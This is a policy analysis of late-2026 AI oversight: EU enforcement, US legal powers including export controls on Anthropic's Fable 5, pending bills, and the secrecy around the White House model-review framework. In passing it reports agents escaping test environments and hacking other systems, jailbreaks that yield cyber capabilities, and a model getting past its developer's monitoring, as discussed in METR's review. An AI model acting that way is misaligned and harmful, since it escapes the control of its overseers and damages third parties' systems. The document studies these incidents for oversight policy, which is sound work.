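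The first cases may begin soon. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly before the end of the month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

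Some lawyers think these incidents fall under Article 2's exclusion for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The exclusion doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, which certainly include a real company's servers that an agent breaks into. But the developers can reply that they never meant to test there. The Commission has a better argument under Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development as well as its use. If a company later sold the model, officials could ask whether its risk assessment had covered an escape during testing. This argument is much weaker for a model that never reaches the market.

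### What a US president can order

No American statute contains an equivalent of Article 92. In May 2026, when the White House was considering a review system, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the president probably could not make it compulsory. They considered three laws and quickly dismissed two, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the Communications Act of 1934, because courts would probably reject such a stretched reading of either.

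The third was the Defense Production Act, which the Biden administration had used to demand reports from developers. Title I lets the president make companies accept and prioritise contracts needed for national defence. Title III lets the government encourage production of critical goods with grants and loan guarantees. Title VII lets it gather information, including by inspecting a company's books, records and property. Ball and Frazier argue that officials normally use this last power to find weak points in supply chains, and that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't fit neatly under any of the three titles.

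The argument is stronger against compulsory testing than against compulsory reporting. Companies answered the Commerce Department's survey in 2024, but no court ruled on whether they had to. Even a generous reading of Title VII would only let officials collect information, not delay a release. The penalty for refusing to answer is small, at most $10,000 and a year in prison. Lying can bring up to five years under the general federal law on false statements.

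Executive Order 14409 invokes no statute, so courts would quickly stop any attempt to turn its review into a mandatory permit, according to Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*.

Ball and Frazier proposed two or three weeks of voluntary testing before release. If the testing revealed a serious danger, the head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency could declare that a significant incident was imminent and use an existing emergency fund to help public bodies and companies protect themselves. They saw reasons for developers to agree, such as avoiding something stricter, but thought the plan's biggest uncertainty was whether developers would. The order Trump signed in June was also voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department used a different law to take two models off the market.

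### Export controls

The directive against Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cited two provisions, according to the Harvard Law Review. The first, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, covers military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. This was an odd choice because the directive applied to foreign nationals from everywhere, and the department didn't explain in its letter which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The second, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and looks like a better fit.

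According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic had a plausible defence in § 734.7, an exception for software already in wide circulation. The defence might have failed because customers could use Fable 5 but not download it, and a court might not treat access to a service as circulation of the software.

It is unclear whether someone who uses a model receives an export. Export law already treats sharing controlled technical knowledge with a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export". Tech Policy Press explains that the government's approach treats access to an AI capability in much the same way, and that it is debatable whether existing law supports this. The Commerce Department earlier concluded that export rules did not cover computing power supplied over the cloud. A court could reconcile the two positions by finding that a model's answers convey controlled knowledge while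 rented chips do not, but the department would have to explain the difference.

Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, sets out the government's case. Export controls have long covered software and intangible technology, and a frontier model has both civilian and military uses. If officials believed that a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access immediately and argue about the technical details later. This is a reasonable argument for a suspension of a few days. It is less convincing for the 18 days that the controls on Fable 5 lasted, especially as the government initially gave Anthropic no details of its concern.

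No court tested any of this, because Anthropic complied and the government lifted the controls. A developer that fought such an order would take a large risk, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under it from the usual statute on court review of federal agencies, and a wilful violation can bring up to 20 years in prison.

This makes export control the most powerful tool that American officials have used against a model so far, but it is poorly suited to safety. The control did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5, and it amounted to a complete recall only because Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality. A developer that could check might have kept serving all its American customers, including criminals.

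### Government contracts and public promises

As a customer, the government can also pressure developers. An agency can make testing a condition of a contract, and a company that refuses loses the sale. According to the Center for American Progress, the Defense Department has been trying since February to have Anthropic designated a "supply chain risk", and the dispute has reached the federal courts. Such a label can discourage other government contractors from using a company's products. But officials can use this pressure in disputes that have nothing to do with safety, and it has little effect on a developer that doesn't want government business.

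The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It can investigate whether a company's safety claims are true, but it can't make a developer submit a model for testing. In October 2026, CBS News reported that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. If a company ignores a subpoena, the FTC can ask a federal court to enforce it. For a first deceptive claim, the FTC generally has to obtain an order against the company, and can seek civil penalties only if the company breaks it.

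The law firm WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress, regulators and state attorneys general. This is sensible legal advice, but it shows a weakness of relying on consumer protection law. Strict enforcement could make safety promises vaguer, because a company that promises nothing specific has little to break.

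### State penalties

California's SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Large developers also may not misstate how well they follow their own safety frameworks. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

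A $1 million penalty equals less than two hours of revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Bad publicity and lawsuits would probably worry the company more, although the state could raise the total by counting several violations. Neither law lets officials demand access to the model itself, so a developer faces no penalty for refusing it.

### Constitutional objections

A mandatory federal system would have to survive challenges under the US Constitution. Courts usually let governments require companies to disclose plain facts about what they sell, but are stricter about requiring opinions on contested subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. On these grounds, a developer would have trouble challenging a requirement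 to report its training compute, but would have a better case against having to write an assessment of how likely its model is to cause a catastrophe.

Blocking a release raises a different free-speech problem, because courts are especially suspicious of rules that require official permission before publication. In *Bernstein* (1999), an appeals panel found that requiring a license to export encryption source code was an unconstitutional restraint of this kind. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding, but developers who publish model weights would surely cite it. Their argument would be weaker than the one for source code, because people can't read weights to learn an idea.

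The James Madison Institute worries about what officials could ask for in return for approving a model. A developer that earns nothing until the government approves its model has a strong reason to make concessions. An administration might first ask for concessions on safety, then on what the model may say about politics. Published technical criteria and quick access to a court would reduce this risk, but the American review in 2026 had neither.

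Inspections also have to satisfy the Fourth Amendment, which protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police read hotel guest registers on demand, because hotels had no chance to contest a demand before complying. The Court recognises exceptions for a few closely regulated industries, including firearms and mining, but AI isn't one of them. An evaluator working inside a developer's office would see far more than a guest register. A law could answer the Court's objection by giving the developer a fast hearing before a neutral official.

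Developers also fear for their trade secrets. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that NetChoice, a technology industry group, raised this objection in June to the auditing rules in a House draft. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government may owe compensation if it discloses data it promised to keep confidential. It also held that a company has no such claim if it submitted the data knowing that officials might share them. Congress could therefore avoid much of the problem by stating in advance which data officials may share and with whom.

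### The bills before Congress

The June draft was the Great American AI Act, by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It combined outside audits with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered it the best federal framework proposed by then, but harmful overall because of its sweeping treatment of state law.

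Senate negotiators tried a similar bargain in September. Their draft would have created a "duty of care" requiring developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would have let the government block unsafe models. Companies could have challenged a block in federal court, and the draft would have overridden state AI laws, Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The senators also considered letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). They disagreed about who should run the tests, and the talks had stalled by the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) report in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

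By December, the debate had shifted to three other bills. Hashim and colleagues note that all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Schiff (Democrat) |
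| Who tests | Private organisations that the government licenses | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations |
| When | Continuously, for the largest developers | Before internal or external deployment | Before release |
| Power to block | Temporary emergency orders, which can also cover development and internal use | The commerce secretary can block a release or issue an emergency halt | No release without approval |
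| Start date | Main rules due within 180 days (July version) | Emergency power almost at once, most other measures after 18 months | Not reported |
| State law | Stronger laws stay, unlike in the July version | Stronger laws stay | Stronger laws stay |

The most carefully described legal power is the FRONTIER Act's emergency power, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains for the July version of the bill. The commerce secretary could issue a 45-day provisional order on a preliminary finding that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. Each order would have to state its basis and the conditions for ending it. The developer could get a fast hearing, at which the government would bear the burden of proof, and then go to court. Disobeying an order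 could cost $10 million a day, or about 73% of daily revenue for a company that takes in $5 billion a year. Most other violations could cost $1 million a day.

An order against Fable 5 would have been hard to justify under these rules. The bill defines catastrophic risk much as California's SB 53 does, with a minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The jailbreak behind the June directive produced results that weaker models could match. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An administration could still try to use export controls by citing a different reason, such as military intelligence.

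The July version also has a serious gap, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 used less than that in a single training run. Unless later modifications pushed them over the threshold, the secretary could not have suspended them under this power, however dangerous they were. The regulator could raise the threshold, but the summary mentions no power to lower it.

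The independence of the outside verification organisations is another weak point. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would each have to retain a licensed verification organisation. The organisation could see unredacted records at any time and would have to report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. But an organisation that depends on a handful of clients has a reason not to upset them. The bill addresses this with federal licensing and an annual report to Congress on the organisations' independence, but these measures may not be enough.

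The SAFE AI Act avoids that conflict by using government evaluators, and it is the only one of the three with bipartisan support. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest. They report that it would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. They also report that it would let CAISI limit how fast a company's capabilities grow or require a certain level of human oversight, so the government could, in effect, forbid fully automated AI research.

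Most of these measures would start only after 18 months. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, models would complete cyber tasks about 14 times as long by the time the testing rules applied. The emergency power would help in the meantime only if someone had already found the danger.

Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The act would create a licensing system that keeps a model off the market until officials approve it, whereas an emergency power like FRONTIER's lets a model go on sale unless they intervene. An overworked regulator would therefore delay releases under MONITOR and miss dangerous models under an emergency power.

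None of these proposals was close to becoming law in early December. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and its sponsors were asking for comments (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors must introduce it again. The new Congress may be more receptive, since Democrats won the November elections, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

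A halt order also works only if the developer can halt its model. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). This requirement would complement any of the three larger bills, especially for agents that can copy themselves or work on other people's computers.

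### Staff and budgets

In a review of one proposal for mandatory assessment, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) observed that such a requirement binds developers only as far as CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with new models. It also suggested that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private assessment industry.

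The government would need only 30 evaluators to place six in each of five companies, as METR has done at Anthropic. At an assumed $300,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $9 million a year. That is almost all of CAISI's $10 million budget, and it doesn't include computing or staff to check the evaluators' work. Congress could easily afford such an agency, but the agency would have to compete with the developers for staff.

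PYMNTS reports that Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed June's improvised decisions partly on a lack of preparation and expert hiring, and called the result "almost vibes-based". A House committee advanced a bill that month to write the centre into law and authorise funding for it, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Permanent legal status would help with recruitment, because few experts will leave a well-paid job for an agency that the next secretary could abolish. The bill would only authorise the funding, so Congress would still have to vote for the spending each year.

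The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they also handle research funding and industrial policy. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic at the same time, it will need people who can read thousands of pages of technical records while others keep checking every new model.

### Foreign developers and published weights

The AI Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based, and foreign developers generally have to appoint a representative in the EU. The Commission's most effective measure against a foreign developer that refuses access is to keep its model off that market. A fine is less useful against a company with no office, bank account or customers in Europe.

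The FRONTIER Act would cover any developer operating in American interstate or foreign commerce, which on paper includes many foreign companies. The United States would have trouble collecting penalties of $10 million a day from a Chinese company without American assets, and it couldn't send evaluators to the company's offices in China. It could put pressure on the American businesses that host or use the company's models.

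Published weights are even harder to control. Officials can order a developer to stop offering a model for download, but people who already have a copy can keep running it, and a kill switch on the developer's servers won't affect those copies. Export controls have the same weakness. The June directive did not restrict the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, which found the same software flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. A regulator therefore has to use its powers before an open-weight model is published, which is possible only if the developer is somewhere the regulator can reach.

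## Secrecy and its costs

Officials and outside testers with access to a frontier model learn things that the developer, the government or both want to keep secret. Some of this secrecy protects the public, and some mainly protects whoever is withholding the information. The table separates four things that may be secret, because the case for hiding them varies widely.

| What is secret | Who benefits | Who can't check | What could still be disclosed |
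|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The developer, and anyone a stolen model could harm | Researchers who want to examine the model itself | Supervised access at a secure site |
| Trade secrets, such as training methods | The developer | Customers, rivals and the public | Totals such as training compute, with full details for the regulator only |
| Dangerous test findings | People whose systems have the flaw, and the developer | Other testers, customers and many defenders | The score now, the method after repairs |
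| Rules of the review | Officials, and companies that already know the rules | Everyone else, including smaller developers | Criteria, deadlines and who decides, without the test questions |

The case for secrecy is strongest for model weights, because their theft could do great harm and hardly anyone needs a copy to hold a developer to account.

Trade secrets are harder to judge because the same facts can be both commercially valuable and needed to check a safety claim. A description of how a company monitors its internal agents would help a rival copy the monitoring system, but it would also show whether the system works. As long as the developer decides which facts are secret, it can also withhold embarrassing ones.

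When testers find that a model can do something dangerous, they can usually publish its score before they publish the method that produced it. Once a model is on sale, an attacker learns little from the score because he could try the model himself, but a description of the method is useful to him until someone fixes the flaw. An unreleased model may be an exception, because thieves could learn from a high score whose weights are worth stealing.

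Secrecy about the rules of the review is the hardest kind to justify. One argument for it is that a developer who knew the exact threshold might train a model to score just below it. Another is that a foreign government might learn from the rules which abilities American officials can't yet measure. The first argument makes little sense for the American framework, because large developers are almost the only outsiders who have seen it.

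### The unpublished framework

The framework for the voluntary American review was ready by 1 August 2026. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two days later the White House would not disclose its contents or who had seen it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials planned to give the details only to participating companies. The White House declined to comment, so at that point it had given no public reason for the secrecy. Forlini could not establish whether officials were worried about national security or didn't want advice from outside experts.

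People familiar with the briefing have leaked some of the contents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Officials reportedly told companies to submit models as close to launch-ready as possible, so the review would cover little of a model's development. They would keep the models in high-security environments, log all access in detail and limit employees' access.

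Nolan takes this last point to mean that a company's own staff might have to stop or reduce their use of the model during the review. If so, the framework restricts internal deployment, which most American rules do not. A 30-day review could then be expensive for a company that relies on the model for research. A developer deciding whether to volunteer would want to know which reading is right.

On 7 August, the nonprofit Protect Democracy filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the framework, the names of participants and the legal authority for the review. It sued four agencies on 1 September, according to its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, almost entirely redacted. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that they contained little beyond the names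 of two White House officials involved in the discussions.

On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 60 pages it had found in response to a narrower request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that it did so despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. However, the government had to list what it was withholding, and the list itself is informative. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes three groups of records:

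- The framework itself is a seven-page document dated 31 July.
- A seven-page draft of an executive order on AI security, from May, is the only record the government cites on its legal authority for the review.
- Another 28 records, 46 pages in all, are messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release.

The messages date from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's restricted preview of GPT-5.6, to 17 September, well after the framework was finished. They support reports that officials were clearing individual customers, and suggest that this continued into the autumn. They don't show whether a company could have ignored the officials.

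The government has now given reasons for its secrecy. It says disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also cites a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of its internal deliberations and legal advice. For the messages about partners, it cites the confidentiality of customer lists that companies submitted.

These reasons are not equally convincing. Companies have a fair claim to keep their customer lists private, and a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool would also interest spies. The claim about internal deliberations looks weaker, because the framework is finished and officials went over it with companies on 4 August. The national security claim is the hardest to assess from outside. A description of the classified tests could well be sensitive, but it is hard to see how the length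 of the review or a complaints procedure could be. The government says it can't separate out any part for release. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on these claims by early November, and the text is still unpublished.

### Developers outside the room

One of Nolan's sources said that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview.

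Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, and their developers disagree about whether this helps them. They avoid a delay of up to 30 days, which helps companies trying to catch up. But some fear that customers will choose closed models, believing the government has approved them. Companies that work with open weights also told Nolan they weren't sure whether they could submit a model, or what would happen if they did.

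Secrecy makes these problems worse whether or not the framework exempts small developers. If they are exempt, they can't show a cautious customer the passage that says so, and if they aren't, they can't prepare for a review. A large company that has seen the framework, however, can plan a launch around it and suggest changes that suit its own products.

On 9 September, 28 organisations asked President Trump to publish the framework. The signatories of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) range from Americans for Prosperity, a conservative group, to Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group. They accept that the government may have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework, but want to see its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They also argue that a framework known only to the largest companies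 could help those companies capture their regulator, and that Congress needs to see it while writing its own rules.

Senators had already suggested a compromise in the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, August 2026). They asked the administration to explain within 30 days how it decides that a model is dangerous enough to restrict, in an unclassified answer with a classified annex if necessary. This would protect sensitive details without hiding the standards, and governments already use the format for many military and intelligence matters.

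The delay also makes the records less useful. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), by the nonprofit Protect Democracy, argued that their value "is measured in weeks", because new models were already going through the review. Congress also had to decide, possibly by 30 September, whether to renew legal protections that the government says a related programme, the Gold Eagle clearinghouse, requires. A court could order full publication next year, too late to inform either that decision or the launches of autumn 2026.

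### The halt to public test reports

The government has also stopped publishing much of what its testers find. In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The framework was finished by August, but ABC News carried a report in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

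The halt seems incomplete. NIST, the centre's parent institute, lists CAISI items on GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, two Chinese open-weight models released after the June instruction. The most likely explanation is that officials still allow reports on Chinese models but not on unreleased or American ones, though they have not announced such a rule.

A policy like this would make some sense, because a report on an unreleased American model could expose a flaw before the developer has fixed it, while CAISI reveals no company's secrets by testing GLM-5.3, which anyone can download. But the risk of exposing a flaw is a reason to delay a report rather than cancel it. American hospitals and banks mostly need to know about the models they are likely to buy, and under this policy their government would publish more about the Chinese alternatives.

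Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House in June to let CAISI publish its research where possible. His *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026) praised the centre's public comparisons of Chinese and American models and its reports of security vulnerabilities, and argued that publishing more research would help developers of models and benchmarks. When officials keep a whole report secret, outsiders cannot examine the methods and find mistakes in the test.

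The British experience suggests that evaluators don't need to keep their findings secret. UK AISI's report on Zero Energy named the models and gave their success rates, times and costs. It also disclosed the setup error that gave the models extra access, so readers could judge how much weight the result deserved.

### American tests before British ones

CAISI says little about American models, so UK AISI's reports matter more. In September the White House moved to control when UK AISI could start testing.

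On 22 September, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to Politico's sources, cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior American official defended the request, saying "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". Kelly also reports that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute twice in a month.

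The official's statement is hard to reconcile with UK AISI's role in attacking the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 before its release in June. The two accounts could both be true if American testers got the model first, but nobody has published the order of access. If the rule appears in the framework, Britain may have been following a policy it couldn't read. Axios had already reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner.

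British access continued. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release in November, which is consistent with the American policy if American agencies went first. There is no public confirmation that they did, or that Anthropic has resumed submitting its models.

There is a reasonable argument for letting American agencies test models first. A tester may discover a flaw in widely used software, and the government responsible for the developer has an interest in hearing about it before a foreign government does, even a friendly one. But launch dates are hard to move, so a longer American test can leave less time for the British one. UK AISI had only four days with GPT-6.2 Astra, though it isn't known whether the American review was the cause. Leaving the institute too little time to test would also mean losing a second opinion from a well-equipped tester.

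The same request would be harder to make about the European Commission. UK AISI gets access only if the developer consents, while the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. If Washington asked a company to wait, the company could also face a binding demand from Brussels to give access without delay.

### What METR saw and the public did not

Secrecy also affects testers who do get access, because they may base their conclusions on evidence that their readers can't see. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, is an example. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer did not intend.

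METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less credit to the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods used would detect a higher risk. Based on examples Anthropic left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

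A reader of the public version could therefore agree with METR that the risk was low and still be wrong about why. The reason matters for the next model, because good monitoring may continue to keep the risk low as models improve, but if the risk is low because the models are limited, it could rise with every release.

Withholding even a few incidents can make a company's monitoring look more reliable than it is. Suppose a company publishes 20 incidents, all of which its monitoring caught. If these were a random sample, a reader could be 95% confident that the monitoring misses no more than about 14% of incidents. Now suppose the company withheld another ten incidents, and the monitoring missed six of them. It then missed 20% of the 30 incidents. The published incidents are accurately reported, but they are a biased sample because the company chose which ones to withhold.

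Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples. A detailed account of how a model got past its monitoring could help an attacker do the same, and could end up in the training data of later models. Anthropic also deserves some credit for showing METR the examples and letting METR say publicly that they had changed its view. Without METR, nobody outside the company would have known that the public version was too favourable.

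### Ways to disclose more

Secure test sites protect a model's weights fairly well, because testers can examine the model there without taking a copy away. But these sites don't determine what testers may publish, or whether anyone outside knows what standard the testers are applying.

The best remedy for secrecy in the rules is to publish the criteria and classify the tests. OpenAI already does something similar by publishing its definition of "Critical" cyber capability without revealing the tasks used to measure it. The government could likewise publish which abilities make a model "covered", how long the review lasts, who makes the decision and how a developer can challenge the decision. Executive Order 14409 classifies the benchmarking process but does not require the rest of the framework to be secret.

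Publishing a threshold would give up some security, since a foreign government would learn roughly what American officials consider dangerous, though it could probably guess most of that from the models those officials restricted in June. Developers might also try to stay just below the threshold. Officials could counter this by keeping the exact score and the test tasks secret and changing the tasks regularly.

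Under the June order, the NSA's director can both set the standard and decide which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that the Defense Department appoint outside assessors who can work with classified material. These would be federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. This arrangement follows FedRAMP, the programme that vets cloud services for government use.

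These centres already have secure buildings, technical staff and contracts with the Defense Department. They don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, and their agreements restrict outside work. The review would take longer, but the Federation considers the delay manageable. If the assessors repeated only the most important tests while the NSA was still working, they might add little time to a 30-day review.

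The weak point is the assessors' independence from the government. The Defense Department would choose them, and it has been in a dispute with Anthropic since February. The centres might be very good at finding technical mistakes in the NSA's tests but much less willing to say that officials had treated one company unfairly. They also couldn't tell the public what they had seen. Cleared assessors are therefore useful in addition to published criteria but can't adequately replace them.

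The Federation also wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and publish criteria for "trusted partners" based on what an organisation does. This would avoid the government's objection about confidential customer lists, because a regional hospital could find out whether it qualifies for early access without learning who else has it. Officials would also find it harder to favour a political ally that plainly didn't meet the criteria.

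Developers will still need to redact some things from evaluators' reports, but it matters who controls the redactions. A developer should have to give a reason for each one, such as security or a trade secret, and an evaluator should be free to say that a redaction affected its conclusions. The list that the government had to produce in the Protect Democracy case could serve as a model. If developers had to publish the number, length and subject of the passages they removed, readers would at least know how much they were missing. A regulator with access to the full report could check whether the developer's reasons were genuine.

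Delayed publication works best for flaws that someone can repair. OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent within one business day, so a delay of a few weeks would have been more than enough. Flaws in hospital equipment or power stations can take much longer to fix. A sensible rule would set a publication date when the test ends and let officials postpone it only for a stated reason, because a delay without a fixed end can easily become permanent. CAISI's "pause", for example, began in June and was still in effect in November.
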